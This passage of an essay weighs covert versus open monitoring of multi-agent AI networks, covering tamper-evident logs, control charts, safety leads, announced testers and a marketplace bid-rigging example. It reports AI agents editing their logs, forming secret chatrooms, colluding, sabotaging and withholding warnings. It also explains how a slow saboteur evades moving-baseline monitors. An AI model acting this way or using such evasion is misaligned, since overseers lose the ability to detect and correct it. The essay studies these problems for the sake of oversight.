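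The limit on contributions weakens the monitor's cover more than any other rule, because a monitor that follows it will fail any loyalty test that involves misconduct. An operator has to accept that the monitor will be unable to join some networks.

#### A complete log of its own acts

The log should hold every command the monitor runs, as well as its messages and rejected drafts. Neither the monitor nor its operator should be able to change the log. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to redact and edit their activity logs (Santos Paulo, 2026, *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom*), and a monitor may run on a similar model.

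A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reproduce from a different text. For each new entry *e*ₖ, the logging software computes

*h*ₖ = *H*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *e*ₖ)

so that each code depends on all the earlier entries. If the software sends the latest code to the approver every hour, nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the match. The chain can't show that an entry is missing because the software never recorded it, so the monitor's traffic should have to pass through the logging software to reach the network at all.

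Such a record would let an outsider check who raised the misconduct first. In Haroon Syed's case, nobody could check this for the weeks before the surviving messages. Routing everything through one gateway could weaken the monitor's cover, because it slows the monitor down and another agent that asks about the monitor's connection could learn that something reads its traffic. The Tencent agent freely disclosed this about itself. But many ordinary agents run behind such gateways, so this alone would probably not give a monitor away.

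#### A stopping condition

Before the monitor enters, the operator should set a date on which it will leave, whatever it has found. Otherwise the operator can keep it there until something happens. If an ordinary network has a 5% chance of some misconduct in any week, an operator that waits half a year has a 74% chance of seeing at least one case (1 − 0.95²⁶). The operator may then report that case as if it had appeared in the first week.

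The operator should also end the operation early if there is a threat to someone outside the network, and should warn that person even if the warning exposes the monitor. The operation should end early, too, if the monitor becomes important to the group, for example if other agents start to wait for its answers or repeat its plans. In the Nuttall case, officers kept pushing long after it was clear that the couple could do little on their own.

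Leaving conspicuously weakens the monitor's cover, especially if a warning to the victim follows. A group that knows the rules could also invent a threat to see who leaves. That trick would work best in a small group, where members notice every departure.

#### Disclosure afterwards

After the monitor leaves, its operator should disclose the monitoring to the people who run the watched agents, the owners of the sites the monitor used, and anyone whose data it kept, if the operator can reach them. The operator should then publish what the monitor did as well as what it saw, including how many agents it approached and how many refused. An independent reader should get the full log.

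Disclosure lets others correct mistakes and can stop the misconduct. The Swarmchasers published their full findings on 14 October 2026. Two days later, Tencent acknowledged the activity, denied that anyone had deliberately targeted Amap, and said it was tightening its access controls and monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The newspaper reported that this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged such an incident.

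The published account should also state what is missing from it. Wijk and colleagues open their report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators on this, but they know who made the statement and can hold them responsible if it is false.

Publishing too early can expose a monitor that is still inside the network, so it would help to set a publication deadline counted from the day the monitor leaves. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker 90 days before they publish, and an operator could commit to a similar deadline.

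### What open methods can do

A covert monitor that obeyed all these rules would be slow, cautious and shut out of the worst networks. These limits are a reason to examine how much open methods achieve without deception.

Researchers can learn a fair amount from networks they build themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), for instance, reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on swarms of Claude agents. These experiments show what such agents may do, but not whether a particular group on the open internet is doing it. Two other methods can be used on a live network, and each has some experimental support.

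#### Watching the whole population for change

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, adapted a tool from factory quality control. The monitor openly asks every agent the same set of questions at regular intervals and converts the answers into numbers. It then summarises the state of the whole population at time *t* as a single value, *S*ₜ. If past values have a mean of *μ* and a standard deviation of *σ*, the chart raises an alarm when

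|*S*ₜ − *μ*| > *kσ*

A small *k* makes the alarm sensitive, and a large one makes false alarms rarer.

The main difficulty is choosing the past values. If they come from a fixed early period, the alarm goes off repeatedly just because the agents are learning. Helm and colleagues therefore use a moving reference period that always covers the latest 200 steps. They tested this on simulated groups of five agents. From step 400, one agent gave a planted answer instead of an honest one in a growing share of its replies, eventually 75%. The alarm rate rose sharply when this increase took 100 steps, but when it took 800, the group was nearly indistinguishable at the least sensitive setting (*k* = 5) from one with no saboteur.

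Suppose a saboteur raises *S* by 0.01*σ* at every step. The latest value is about 1*σ* above the average of the previous 200, because those values are on average about 100 steps old. Random variation aside, that gap is too small to trigger an alarm even at *k* = 2, yet after 800 steps the group has moved by 8*σ*. Helm and colleagues proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that a slow enough saboteur can always get past a moving reference, and conjectured that no monitor can both tolerate honest learning and catch every slow attack.

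The evidence is limited. The comparison of fast and slow sabotage used 100 simulations per condition, with a simple program in place of the language model. Using the chart also requires permission to question every agent, and the chart doesn't show which one is responsible. A platform whose operators all agree could use it, but an outside researcher reading posts on Moltbook could not. Slow change is a problem for a covert monitor too. If it learns what is normal from the group it has joined, its baseline will drift with the group.

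#### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Sometimes a group does harm because none of its members thinks that preventing it is their job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The software could not meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the cost limit.

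A single agent usually leaned further towards safety than a team of eight coders and a project manager. The gap varied greatly between models. For Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent, while for Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. The table shows how much various changes to the team improved on the ordinary team, averaged across all five models.

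| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 points |

Peer review among the agents did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Unlike a reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file in it. An AI read the transcripts and checked whether anyone on a team had tested the complete software, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for about three-quarters of the lead's benefit.

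This is good evidence that an open member with a clear job can make a team safer. The lead doesn't have to hide its role, so it can ask anything, object in public and repair what it finds. A covert monitor has to avoid or limit all of these. However, naming a lead had uneven results for two of the five models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams of one model still fell 8 points short of a single agent even with both the lead and the specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, in teams where every member was trying to do the assigned job.

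So the result is about neglect, and nobody knows how a safety lead would fare against a conspiracy. Notebookcheck reports that only a handful of the agents that attacked Hugging Face considered warning OpenAI, and that none did. One suggested reaching a human through the access they had gained, but another rejected the idea. A lead chosen from among those agents might have joined in. A lead from outside the group that answered to a human and had a working channel for raising the alarm would have had a better chance. The whistleblowers in the DeepMind swarm had no such channel.

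### Announcing that some members are testers

A network's operator can take a middle course between an open auditor and a secret monitor by announcing that covert tests take place without saying which members are testers.

American housing law has relied on similar undercover testers for decades. In 1978 two testers for a fair-housing group, Sylvia Coleman, who was black, and Kent Willis, who was white, separately asked a company near Richmond, Virginia, about renting apartments. The company repeatedly told Coleman that it had none and told Willis that it did. In Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Coleman could sue even though she didn't want an apartment. The law gave everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, and the company had lied to her, even if she expected it to. Willis could not sue on that ground, because the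 company had told him the truth.

The US Department of Justice has run its own testing programme since 1992 and says so publicly. Landlords know that any caller might be a tester, but they don't know which callers are.

Housing testers follow both of the rules suggested earlier almost by design. They ask only what any customer would ask, and they don't urge anyone to discriminate. Because they work in matched pairs, the answer the second tester gets shows what the first would have been told without the trait being tested. For example, two AI testers could make identical requests to a trading agent, with only one claiming to work for a competitor.

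The main attraction of announcing tests is deterrence. Suppose an agent would gain *g* by proposing a forbidden deal to an honest accomplice and lose *L* if it proposed the deal to a tester. If a share *t* of the members are testers, the proposal stops being worthwhile when *tL* > (1 − *t*)*g*, which means

*t* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

One tester in every ten members is enough if the loss is nine times the gain, but half the network would have to be testers if the loss only equals the gain. Raising the penalty is therefore usually better than adding testers.

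Testers that don't exist might also deter an agent. Pappa and Williams, in *The Agentic AI Army That Never Was*, suggest that an imaginary army of AI defenders might influence attackers more than a real one, and note that even imagined deception can deter. A commenter on *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* wanted builders to reveal that they have set a trap, but not what or where it is. Ozyrus replied that public discussion is useful partly because it lets early rogue agents know that people are setting traps.

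Bluffing is risky, though, because agents may call the bluff, as some did in the DeepMind swarm. The formula also assumes that agents weigh consequences, which they don't reliably do. Forbidden posts became more common when Ozer and colleagues announced an auditor.

Announced testing may also make agents trust one another less. Anderson expects that getting agents to cooperate at all will be a difficult balance, and an agent that treats every colleague as a possible spy may stop sharing warnings and half-finished work as well as exploits. How much this matters depends largely on what testers report. An honest landlord loses only a few minutes to a tester. If AI testers likewise recorded only clear violations and never tempted anyone, an honest agent would have little to fear from confiding in one. Agents would have good reason to distrust one another if testers entrapped them or reported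 harmless jokes.

Agents that know about the tests will also suspect a test more often, so the results are weaker evidence of how they behave when they think they won't be caught. An operator that mainly wants to prevent misconduct can accept that, but one that wants to measure it probably shouldn't announce the tests.

### A worked decision

In a hypothetical marketplace, 60 suppliers' AI agents bid for hospitals' orders of gloves and syringes. Six of them seem to take turns winning. If each of the six were equally likely to win every order, the chance of six orders in a row going to six different sellers would be 6!/6⁶, or about 1.5%. That is suspicious, but it would happen regularly by chance in a marketplace with hundreds of such groups. The sellers may also alternate without colluding, because one that has just won an order may have no stock left for the next.

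The marketplace should start with its logs, since it already has them and reading them deceives nobody. The logs are enough if all contact between sellers passes through the marketplace, or if stock records explain the pattern. If the sellers could be talking elsewhere, the marketplace should next search public pages for odd names and reused phrases. Axios reports that these clues led to the discovery of more agent message boards after the German wiki report.

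Suppose that this turns up nothing and the marketplace puts the chance of a bid-rigging ring at 30%. Suspending the six sellers would cost the hospitals $400,000 in delays if the sellers are innocent. Leaving a real ring alone would cost them $600,000. Suspension makes sense only if the chance of a ring, *q*, satisfies

*q* × 600,000 > (1 − *q*) × 400,000

which means above 40%. At 30%, the marketplace leaves them alone and expects to lose 0.3 × $600,000 = $180,000.

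It then considers a covert monitor that poses as another seller. The monitor reports a ring 70% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. Whenever it reports a ring, the marketplace suspends the sellers. The other option is an open auditor that can demand an explanation for any bid and delay a sale.

| What the marketplace does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Leaves the sellers alone | $180,000 |
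| Uses a covert monitor with 5% false reports | $68,000 |
| Uses a covert monitor with 40% false reports | $166,000 |
| Uses a covert monitor with 45% false reports | $180,000 |
| Appoints an open auditor that prevents three-quarters of a ring's harm | $45,000 |

False reports include reports of rings that the monitor started itself. If the monitor hints that sellers could take turns and innocent sellers agree, the false-report rate rises, and at 45% the monitor is worth nothing. The marketplace would therefore need to estimate the monitor's effect on sellers before it could tell which row applied to it.

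The open auditor is the best choice on these figures, even before counting the harm of deceiving 60 companies. If the rotation stops when the auditor arrives, the hospitals get fair prices, though nobody may ever learn whether there was a ring. The covert monitor does better only if the auditor would prevent less than about 62% of the harm, for instance because the ring would move its talks to a private channel and carry on.

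Even then, the marketplace would need some sign that the private channel exists and a legal way for the monitor to enter it. Entering legally could easily be the harder part, because a ring might ask a newcomer to rig a bid before telling it anything. Bid-rigging is a crime in many countries, and a private company can't authorise it. In that case the marketplace should keep its monitor out and take its records to the competition authority.
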